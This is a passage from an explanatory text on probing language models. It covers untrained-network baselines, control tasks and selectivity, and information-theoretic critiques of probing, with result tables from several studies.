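Training the network seems to add only three points on part of speech when the probe is trained on all the labels. When the probe has only a few hundred labelled sentences, training the network adds twenty points, and the untrained network does worse than the lookup table.

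Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words with their tags, which requires seeing each combination during training. To test this, they trained probes to name the word a few positions away from the current one, choosing among about 1,000 mid-frequency words. Probes on the untrained networks did better at this than probes on any trained network. The trained networks still did better on tags, which is strong evidence that their tagging scores don't come from memorised word combinations alone.

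The untrained networks are also useful for checking claims about where a network stores a property. Earlier work on translation networks had found that part of speech was easier to decode from the first layer than from the second. The untrained network had the same pattern, with 93.7 percent in the first layer and 90.5 percent in the second, so the ordering may come from the architecture rather than from training.

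### What each version holds constant

"Untrained" covers several different baselines, and they answer different questions.

| Version | What it shares with the trained network | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at their initial values | Architecture and vocabulary | Everything learned, including the scale of the weights |
| All weights redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Architecture, vocabulary and the scale of each matrix | Everything else learned |
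| Trained word embeddings under random upper layers | Architecture, vocabulary and whatever the embeddings learned | What the upper layers learned |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | Architecture, vocabulary and the exact set of values in each matrix | The arrangement of those values |

Keeping the trained embeddings in an otherwise untrained model usually makes the baseline harder to beat, because embeddings already group similar words. If the trained network scores higher than this baseline, that shows only that its upper layers learned something useful for the task. If the two score the same, training may still have produced the property in the embeddings.

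The scale of the weights matters because it affects how activations grow from layer to layer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three versions on Pythia, a family of open language models. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more closely than the networks at their initial values did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the redrawn weights match the scale of the trained ones. Shuffling would preserve more, including the few very large weights that a Gaussian with the same variance rarely produces.

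### Random layers on top of trained word vectors

Conneau and colleagues used this design for the random networks in the tense experiment. Tense was one of ten tasks. These are the results on five others for a recurrent network that takes the maximum of each activation over the sentence:

| Task | Averaged embeddings (%) | Untrained network (%) | Trained to translate into French (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
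| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been swapped for another | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| The sequence of top-level phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |

Even without training, the random layers beat the averaged embeddings on four of the five tasks. Conneau and colleagues explain that repeated multiplication by a random matrix marks each word's position, which averaging discards. Training the layers added four to ten points on three tasks and nothing on the swapped-word task, and it made individual words much harder to recover.

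Small design choices change the baseline a lot. Taking the recurrent network's last activations instead of the maximum over the sentence lowered the untrained score for the swapped word from 73.3 to 51.1 percent, about chance. An untrained baseline therefore has to match the trained network both in its layers and in how it turns activations into a vector.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, found a smaller contribution from architecture. They probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer that gives each word a fixed vector, for eight kinds of linguistic label. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the probe finds. Probes on the fixed word vectors averaged 75.4, and probes on the full model averaged 84.4. They then replaced all weights above the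 word vectors with random orthonormal matrices, which mix a vector's components without changing its length. The random layers improved on the word vectors, but the learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of the nine-point gain.

They also gave the probe a small trainable filter over the fixed word vectors, covering one word on each side. This closed 72 percent of the gap to full ELMo, far more than the random layers did. So a network can beat its untrained version by a wide margin even when most of its advantage is available from adjacent words. Local context couldn't supply information from further away, however. On grammatical relations between two words, both the random layers and the filters got worse quickly as the words moved apart, while full ELMo lost only 7 points between adjacent words and words at a distance of eight.

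### A random-model floor in a 2026 study

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, build the untrained baseline into the score itself. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, and asked whether the models had learned who did what to whom. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", a linear classifier had to find the first and last words of the answer. They report

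E = (F1_frozen − F1_random) / (F1_full − F1_random)

where F1_frozen is the score with the pretrained transformer layers held fixed, F1_random the score with random layers, and F1_full the score after training the whole model on the task. It has the same form as Garg's measure of how far a probe gets from floor to ceiling, with an untrained model as the floor.

| Parameters outside the embeddings | Random layers (F1) | Pretrained layers (F1) | Whole model trained (F1) | E |
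|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

Random layers alone reach more than half of the 44.7, which would look like two thirds of the attainable score without the floor. E also needs careful interpretation, because it can fall while the lead of the pretrained layers over the random ones grows. As the models get larger, that lead rises from 12 to 19 points, but E falls because the ceiling rises faster.

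A larger problem is that Griffiths and Musolesi trained the word embeddings along with the classifier, in both the pretrained and the random model. Strictly speaking, this is not a probe, because part of the network changes. They did it because the input used a separator token that had not served that role in pretraining. In a stricter version, they froze every embedding except the separator's. The lead over random layers then shrank to 3.6 points for the largest model and 2.7 for the next largest, and neither of the two smaller models had a significant lead. With the stricter scores and the same ceiling, the formula gives an E of about 0.10 for the largest model, instead of 0.47.

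The stricter figure is the better estimate of what a classifier can extract directly from the pretrained layers, but it probably understates what those layers contribute. The random models scored slightly lower with trainable embeddings than without them. Trainable embeddings helped only when the layers above had been pretrained, so those layers must contain something that becomes useful when the embeddings are adjusted.

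### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same check applies to methods that don't use labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each unit will correspond to a recognisable concept. To score this automatically, they have a language model describe a unit from examples of text that activate it, then test whether the description helps identify which words in other text activate it.

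Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They also ran the trained model on inputs where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance. So a random network can yield describable units as long as each word has the same vector every time it occurs.

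Units in the random models tended to respond to one word or a handful of words at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average score didn't capture this difference. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. The difference in scores between trained and random models was also clearer among the smaller models, and the paper cites earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which sparse autoencoders did considerably better on trained networks.

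### When trained and untrained models tie

If a probe scores the same on trained and untrained networks, training may have added nothing. The swapped-word task of Conneau and colleagues is a good test of this. Their untrained recurrent network scored 73.3 percent, and six of the seven trained versions scored between 73.2 and 73.6, though they had learned tasks as different as translating into Finnish and producing parse trees. With 10,000 test sentences, the sampling error of each score is under half a point, so it is unlikely to mask a large difference. The score also stayed mostly flat during training. Conneau and colleagues infer that the architecture already encodes what this network can capture about the task.

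On the same task, however, their convolutional network scored 61.4 percent untrained and 72.8 percent after learning to translate into German. Several other networks also scored close to 73.5 percent, which looks more like a limit set by the dataset than a coincidence. A classifier that counted word pairs scored 39.9 percent, which Conneau and colleagues took as confirmation that superficial cues don't reveal the swapped word. But a score ten points below chance suggests that word pairs do predict the label, with the relationship reversed between training and test sentences. The networks may be using a related quirk of the data.

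A tie can also depend on how many labels the probe had. Zhang and Bowman's results for supertags include one between an untrained network and an autoencoder trained on 63 million sentences:

| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained network (%) | Autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.4 | 83.2 |
| 10 percent | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| 1 percent | 60.9 | 66.8 |

With 500 labelled sentences, training would have seemed to help; with 5,000, to make no difference; and with 50,000, to do harm.

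A more general reason to expect ties is that a random network preserves nearly all the information in its input, and no network can add any. Given unlimited labels, a flexible enough probe should therefore do at least as well on an untrained network as on any trained one. Training can still make a property easier to decode, but a probe with plenty of labels is a poor way to measure that.

If a trained model and an untrained one tie, the trained model's high score doesn't show that it learned anything, but the tie is only weak evidence that it learned nothing. Repeating both probes with fewer labels takes little work and would have settled the question in Zhang and Bowman's case. Hewitt and Liang found a similar tie between ELMo's second layer and an untrained network, and distinguished the two by measuring selectivity.

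## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe on a trained network can memorise words and their usual tags, just as a probe on an untrained one can. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a particular probe could memorise from the trained activations, which the untrained baseline doesn't show.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about their paper, explains the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech. The representation distinguishes only two groups of words, but a probe that can also identify individual words can memorise how to split one of the groups and score well on all three parts of speech. The post compares crediting the representation for that score to crediting a camera with image classification because someone can train a network to label its photographs.

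### A control task for part of speech

Hewitt and Liang distinguish a word type, such as "run" in general, from its tokens, which are the individual occurrences of "run" in a text. Suppose the training data is the sentence "the dogs run to the park" and the test data is "the run tired the dogs". The control task then takes four steps:

1. Draw one random tag for each word type, paying no attention to its grammar.
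2. Relabel both sentences with these tags, so that all four occurrences of "the" get the same one.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations, with the random tags as labels, and score it on the test sentence.
4. Subtract this score from the probe's score on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

| Word type | Real tag in training | Real tag in test | Control tag in both |
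|---|---|---|---|
| the | article | article | verb |
| dogs | noun | noun | preposition |
| run | verb | noun | article |
| to | preposition | – | noun |
| park | noun | – | noun |
| tired | – | verb | noun |

A probe that has memorised "run" as a verb will mislabel it in a test sentence where it is a noun. The probe can solve the control task by memorising, because "run" keeps the same random tag in every context.

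A control task has to meet two requirements. The first, which Hewitt and Liang call structure, is that a token's label depends only on its word type. Giving every token a fresh random label would produce a shuffled-label control, which doesn't detect whether a probe has memorised labels for individual words. The second requirement, randomness, is that each type's label is drawn independently. Otherwise the labels might follow a pattern the network had already learned. When both requirements are met, the probe can succeed only by identifying the word type and using its memorised label. In their experiments, Hewitt and Liang drew labels from the 45 real tags in proportion to how often each occurs, which keeps the control's label frequencies close to those of the real task.

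Test words that don't occur in training limit the control score. In the example, four of the five test tokens have types that occur in training, but the probe can only guess the label of "tired". Its expected score is therefore at most 80 percent, plus whatever guessing adds on that word. The real task doesn't have this limit, since a probe may be able to tag a new word from its ending or its neighbours. This difference can account for part of a positive selectivity.

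### Random behaviours for dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, the links in a parse tree between each word and the word it depends on. In "the dogs run", "the" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" depends on "run". For each word, the probe has to pick the position of the word it depends on.

Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word type one of three behaviours, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A fixed random position wouldn't work as a label, because position 12, for example, doesn't exist in a six-word sentence. If "dogs" is assigned the third behaviour, it attaches to "park" in the training sentence above and to itself in the test sentence, where it comes last. The resulting links don't form a tree, but the real task doesn't require one either, because it scores each word separately.

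### Which probes are selective

Hewitt and Liang ran most of their experiments on the first recurrent layer of ELMo, with 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with grammatical annotations. They compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default. The table gives their part-of-speech results. Because of rounding, a few of the published selectivities differ by 0.1 from the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control task accuracy.

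| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
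| Two hidden layers, with dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 on random tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the larger probe's small advantage may come from its extra capacity. Using a linear probe is not a sufficient safeguard, though, because it still gets 71 percent of the random tags right.

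Dropout was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. During training it sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero, here 40 percent. It made the probes with hidden layers slightly less selective. This makes sense because dropout is meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorising words creates no such gap when the same words recur in the test set.

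Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better. It lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and the control score by 12 points. The smaller probe has to pass all its information about a word through ten numbers. Apparently that is enough to distinguish 45 tags that the representation already separates, but not to store thousands of unrelated pairs of words and labels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, could also produce accurate and selective probes, but only at certain strengths.

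Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the real task needs fewer examples than the control task. But some of the gain must arise simply because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task.

The results for dependency edges are less clear. The simplest probe here is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single weight matrix.

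| Probe | Real edges (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Two hidden layers, with dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |

Hewitt and Liang's text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but their table lists that figure for the version with dropout. The gap between the default probes is therefore smaller than the text suggests. Dropout clearly makes the bilinear probe more selective, so its failure to improve selectivity is specific to probes with hidden layers. Those probes were also the most accurate on real edges, even at settings that Hewitt and Liang had picked by hand for selectivity. From this, they infer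 that a bilinear probe misses some of the syntax in ELMo, and that a less selective probe may sometimes be worth using.

ELMo's selectivities of 26.0 for tags and 6.6 for edges can't be compared to judge which it encodes better, because the control accuracies subtracted aren't on the same scale. The tag control has 45 possible labels per word, and the edge control has three possible behaviours.

A selectivity of 4.5 also doesn't mean that the probe got its other 92.8 points by memorising. The control measures how much the probe can memorise when it has no other way to succeed, and the probe may memorise much less when the representation offers an easier way. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) go further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They call the choice between a probe that reads linguistic structure and one that learns the task a false dichotomy, and instead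 compare representations with context-free versions of themselves.

Hewitt and Liang checked whether the less selective probes behave differently on real tags. They trained ten linear probes and ten with one hidden layer, and compared the mistakes by hand. The probes with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But they often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the linear probes correctly chose the singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden layer lets the probe combine separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that the representation doesn't make. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few examples and concerns combining features more than memorising words.

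### Two layers of ELMo and an untrained network

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's pretrained word vectors. The control scores in this table are their reported accuracies minus their reported selectivities.

| Representation | Linear probe: real / control (%) | Selectivity | One hidden layer: real / control (%) | Selectivity |
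|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 / 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 / 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 / 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 / 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1 because it is closer to the input, and that this may explain its probes' higher accuracy, rather than a better representation of part of speech. According to the blog post, the result doesn't confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

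The caution is right, because a layer can gain selectivity just by losing information. If layer 2 represented part of speech exactly as layer 1 does but distinguished individual words less well, it would have a lower control score and therefore higher selectivity. So researchers can't use selectivity to rank layers by how much information they contain about a property.

The same problem affects Aduah and Meyer's *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). They built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and probed seven language models layer by layer. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and levelled off in the deeper ones, and they conclude that syntactic information concentrates in the middle to last layers. But selectivity would also rise if the representations steadily lost word identity, because accuracy on the control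 task would fall even if accuracy on the real tags stayed flat. Readers therefore need to see both accuracies alongside the selectivity curve.

The comparison with the untrained network is more convincing. A probe with a hidden layer tags equally well from layer 2 and from the untrained network, so accuracy alone doesn't show that ELMo's training added anything to layer 2. However, the probe can memorise 95.5 percent of random labels from the untrained network and only 88.2 percent from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on layer 2 has less access to word identity, so its accuracy must come from something that emerged in training. That conclusion is a little too strong, since 88.2 percent still leaves plenty of word identity to use. Still, a layer that confuses "dog" with "cat" but not with "bark" has grouped words in a way that helps with tagging, and there is no reason to expect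 that grouping in a random network.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every probe. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe for dependency edges has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, and is five points more accurate on layer 1. They nevertheless write that layer 2 is more selective for both tasks and all probes.

### A prompting method that memorises well

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks and untrained networks rank probing methods in opposite orders. To get a word's part of speech without training a separate classifier, they gave GPT-2 the sentence followed by the word and took the label symbol with the highest probability of coming next. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the input. They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers.

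| Method | GPT-2: real / control (%) | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2: real / control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 / 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.6 / 6.6 | | 12.6 / 6.6 |

On the untrained model, prompting barely beats guessing the most common tag, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the method learns little by itself. But prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. To resolve this conflict, they question whether a control score reflects only the probe. All three control scores fall on the untrained model, and prompting's drops from 74.5 to 7.7, whereas a score that reflected only the probe should stay the same whatever representation the probe reads.

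This is a fair objection to Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task. It is less damaging to selectivity, which they compute for a probe on a particular representation. Their control scores vary from 65 to 76 percent for the same linear probe. GPT-2 can't have learned the random labels in advance, but it can make words easier or harder to identify, which affects the control score.

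The low scores on the untrained model are also weaker evidence for prompting than they seem. The prefix influences the computation in every layer, so the method can use GPT-2's own abilities to store the labels, and a model with random weights lacks those abilities. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random model may also hinder learning. The method's failure there shows that it needs a trained model to learn anything. With a trained model, it learned three quarters of a set of arbitrary labels, so the control task is the better guide to whether it could have learned the real task from its training data.

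The table also shows why selectivities from different studies shouldn't be compared. The probe with hidden layers has a selectivity of 24.4 here, while similar probes had about 4 in Hewitt and Liang's default setting. Li and colleagues used a different model and corpus, and made one pass through the training data instead of the roughly forty that Hewitt and Liang allowed.

### Sentences and other inputs that don't recur

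Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. The difficulty comes from the structure requirement. Words recur between training and test, so a probe can reuse the labels it memorised for them, but sentences almost never recur. If every sentence gets its own random label, the control score stays at chance however much the probe can memorise.

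The term "control task" is nevertheless used in such cases. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and leave out the requirement about word types. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question in a visual benchmark one random answer letter, retrains its linear probes and treats a control score above chance as a sign of the probe's capacity. But the probes are cross-validated, so each is tested on questions it hasn't seen, and even a probe with unlimited memory should score about 25 percent. The paper's selectivities of more than 25 points are useful as margins over chance, but they don't measure capacity, because the control is a shuffled-label control.

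Whole sentences rarely recur, but a researcher can often assign random labels to a smaller unit that does. For tense, this unit would be the form of the main verb. Each form gets a random tense and keeps it in every sentence. The other option is to use different words in the training and test sets, as Conneau and colleagues did with verb forms and Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy did for three sentence-level properties in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). This works only for properties spread over many words. English articles, for example, are too few to split between the two sets.

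Aduah and Meyer abandoned control tasks for two of their three properties, news topic and named entities, and used untrained networks as baselines instead. A topic label belongs to the whole article, and a named entity can be several words long. One could give each distinct name a random category, but names that occur only once would lower the maximum accuracy a probe could reach on the control task. The untrained baselines do not measure the probe's capacity.

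### Counting letters in unseen words

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks don't apply to their study at all. They trained linear probes on several open language models to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word. They offer four reasons for leaving out the control:

- No word in the test set occurs in training, so memorised words are of no use.
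- When the model splits a word into several tokens, the combination of tokens in a test word is also new.
- A token's identity doesn't reveal its spelling, so a probe needs real information about letters.
- A linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

The first reason is good. The training and test sets share no words, so a probe can do no better than chance on a word-level control task, and they would have learned nothing about memorising by running one.

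The second reason is weaker, because the probe isn't given the whole combination. For words of several tokens, Datta and colleagues probed the activations at the last one. If the model splits "kindness" and "darkness" so that both end in the token "ness", a probe for the letter "s" can learn from "kindness" that this ending goes with a count of two, and apply that to "darkness". The third reason doesn't exclude this either. A token's identity doesn't reveal its letters, but the probe can learn about them from the training labels, at least for tokens that recur. The fourth reason overstates what linearity guarantees, since Hewitt and Liang's default linear probe learned 71 percent of its random tags.

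A control task could measure the problem by giving each final token a random count and keeping the same split of words between the training and test sets. The ceiling would then depend on how many test words end in a token from the training set. Alternatively, the researchers could keep the final tokens in the two sets separate as well. Their argument is strongest in the one setting of three where they did this, in which the probe counts letters within single tokens and no token occurs in both sets.

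Neither remedy would rule out every shortcut. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could use length to beat chance even on words and tokens absent from its training data. A text-only baseline that predicts the count from length would show how accurate this shortcut can be.

### Random labels by position

In other experiments, the recurring item is a position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two language models solve questions from 25 reasoning tasks step by step. They copied the activations at each generated token into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted these labels on unseen questions with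 an average AUC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by estimating a token's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two controls. The origin control gives each position one random label, shared by all activations there. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer depend on anything else.

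| Model | Real labels (AUC) | Origin control (AUC) | Within-position control (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control applies Hewitt and Liang's design to positions instead of words. It has both structure and randomness, and it measures how well the probe can recognise positions and memorise an arbitrary label for each. The within-position control is a shuffle within groups. It is more useful here because a probe can beat chance on it only by predicting each position's success rate, which is the suspected shortcut. Its score of about 0.55 therefore estimates what a probe would score using the shortcut alone, and the real probes do much better. They beat this control for both models on all 25 tasks, although on one task the Qwen probe scored only 0.52, which was 0.04 above the control.

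The within-position control also works when a probe trained on one task is tested on another. The origin control is useless there because the random labels for one task's positions are unrelated to those for the other's. In these cross-task tests, the within-position controls scored 0.52 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen, and the real probes scored higher by an average of 0.15 and 0.12.

These controls rule out position as an explanation, but little else. Activations from an easy question may recover the answer whatever position they come from. A probe that detects easy questions would therefore outperform both controls, because the shuffle mixes labels from different questions. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this. Activations at some tokens, such as numbers, may also recover the answer more often than those at words like "the". The original control, with one label per word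 type, would be the right test for that.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) deals with position in a similar way. The study probes small networks that must track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserves how common each label is at each position. For nested brackets, the real probes scored 100 percent and the control probes scored 24 percent, the same as predicting from position alone.

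### Error reduction for numeric targets

Selectivity subtracts one accuracy from another, which doesn't carry over well to numeric targets. A difference of 500 kilometres or of two million inhabitants is hard to interpret by itself. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, divide instead:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

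An error reduction of 1 means that the probe makes no errors, 0 that it does no better than on the control, and a negative value that it does worse. In one study, probes predicted the coordinates and populations of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories from the representations of their names. The control error was the average over ten shuffles of the targets. For the coordinates of cities, a probe with one hidden layer had an error reduction of 0.67 on Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings, 0.59 on the large version of the language model BERT and 0.42 on GPT-2. The probe on Word2Vec therefore had a third of the control's error, and the static embeddings did better than all five language models. Since each place has its own target, these controls can't show whether a probe memorises. A version closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give each word a random number and keep it wherever the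 word occurs.

Dividing by the control's error makes a probe look good when the control's error is large. When Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict countries' populations, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models, at 0.37. Its probe made the largest errors on the real task, but its errors on the control were larger still. Researchers should therefore report both errors next to the ratio.

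The formula also works for classification, where it can lead to a different conclusion from selectivity. For linear probes on ELMo, it gives 0.90 for both layers and 0.85 for the untrained network. Layer 2 makes about a fifth more errors than layer 1 on both the real and the random tags, so its advantage in selectivity disappears when the errors are divided. With one hidden layer in the probe, layer 2 stays ahead, at 0.75 against 0.63 for layer 1 and 0.36 for the untrained network. Selectivity and the formula both favour ELMo over the untrained network.

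## Alternatives to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's ability to memorise by changing its labels, and then subtract it. Other researchers have kept the labels and changed the representation, the way of scoring the probe, the probe's input, or the network's training data. The most direct challenge to control tasks came from researchers who saw no need for the subtraction.

### The argument for the strongest probe

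Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Their argument has four steps, in which z is the property, h the representation and x the input, as before.

1. Probing asks how much information a representation carries about a property. The natural measure of this is mutual information, I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h). H(z) is the entropy of the property, which is the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known.
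2. A probe gives a lower bound on this quantity. Its average loss on unseen data, in bits, equals H(z | h) plus a penalty for every way in which its probabilities differ from the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so H(z) minus the loss can't exceed I(z; h), and a better probe brings the estimate closer to the true value.
3. A representation can't hold more information about the property than the input does, and a probe can't add any. Whatever the probe learns to predict from h must have been available in h, and the question of whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task is therefore a false dichotomy.
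4. A network such as BERT almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different vector, so in principle one could work back from the vector to the sentence. In that case I(z; h) = I(z; x), and the representation holds exactly as much information as the text.

The fourth step is an objection to probing itself. A perfect probe would get the same result from any network that keeps its inputs distinct, trained or untrained, so it would measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, not any property of the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and call the search for syntax in such representations "nonsensical" under their definition.

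They also object directly to control tasks. They argue that giving each word type a single label removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, and that the best possible solution is then a lookup table. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, since it is part of knowing a language. The first two points describe the design accurately, but Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that a lookup table can solve. The third seems to confuse the learner of a language with the probe. A person who knows a language has memorised its words, and a language model may have too, but selectivity concerns what the probe memorises from the researcher's labels.

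### Control functions and BERT in eleven languages

In place of a control task, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function, c, which deliberately throws away part of the representation. Theirs reduces h to the word's identity and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The information gain is the difference that this makes:

G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

H(z) appears in both terms and cancels, so in practice the researcher trains one probe on the network's vectors and another on the fixed vectors, then subtracts the first probe's loss from the second's.

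They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. The fixed vectors were either static fastText embeddings or "one-hot" vectors, which only identify the word. For each comparison they trained 50 probes of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The figures below are in bits.

| Language and task | H(z) | Loss from BERT | Loss from fastText | Loss from one-hot | Gain over fastText |
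|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| English, dependency labels | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Turkish, dependency labels | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

For part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9 percent of H(z). For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12 percent. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech depends mostly on the word itself and is a poor test of what a network encodes about context.

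The Turkish result of −0.13 shouldn't be possible, because the control function takes h as its input and so, by the third step above, can't contain more information than h. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to limited training data. BERT's vectors may determine the word, but 38,000 labelled tokens weren't enough for the probe to learn to recover it. If so, the estimates depend on how easily a probe can use each representation, which the definition was supposed to exclude.

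### Ease of extraction

The argument is valid if one accepts its first step, but most critics have rejected that step. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare an encrypted document with the original. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information does not depend on how much work decryption takes. Numbering every possible sentence would also preserve all the information in BERT's vectors, but nobody would find the numbers as useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

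Their replacement is usable information, or V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The researcher first picks a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(z | h) is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach, and the usable information is

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase from one layer to the next, as it presumably did in Alain and Bengio's image classifier. If V, the set of functions the probe can use, contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. The choice of V is therefore a hypothesis about how the property is encoded, and Hewitt and colleagues don't say which choice is right.

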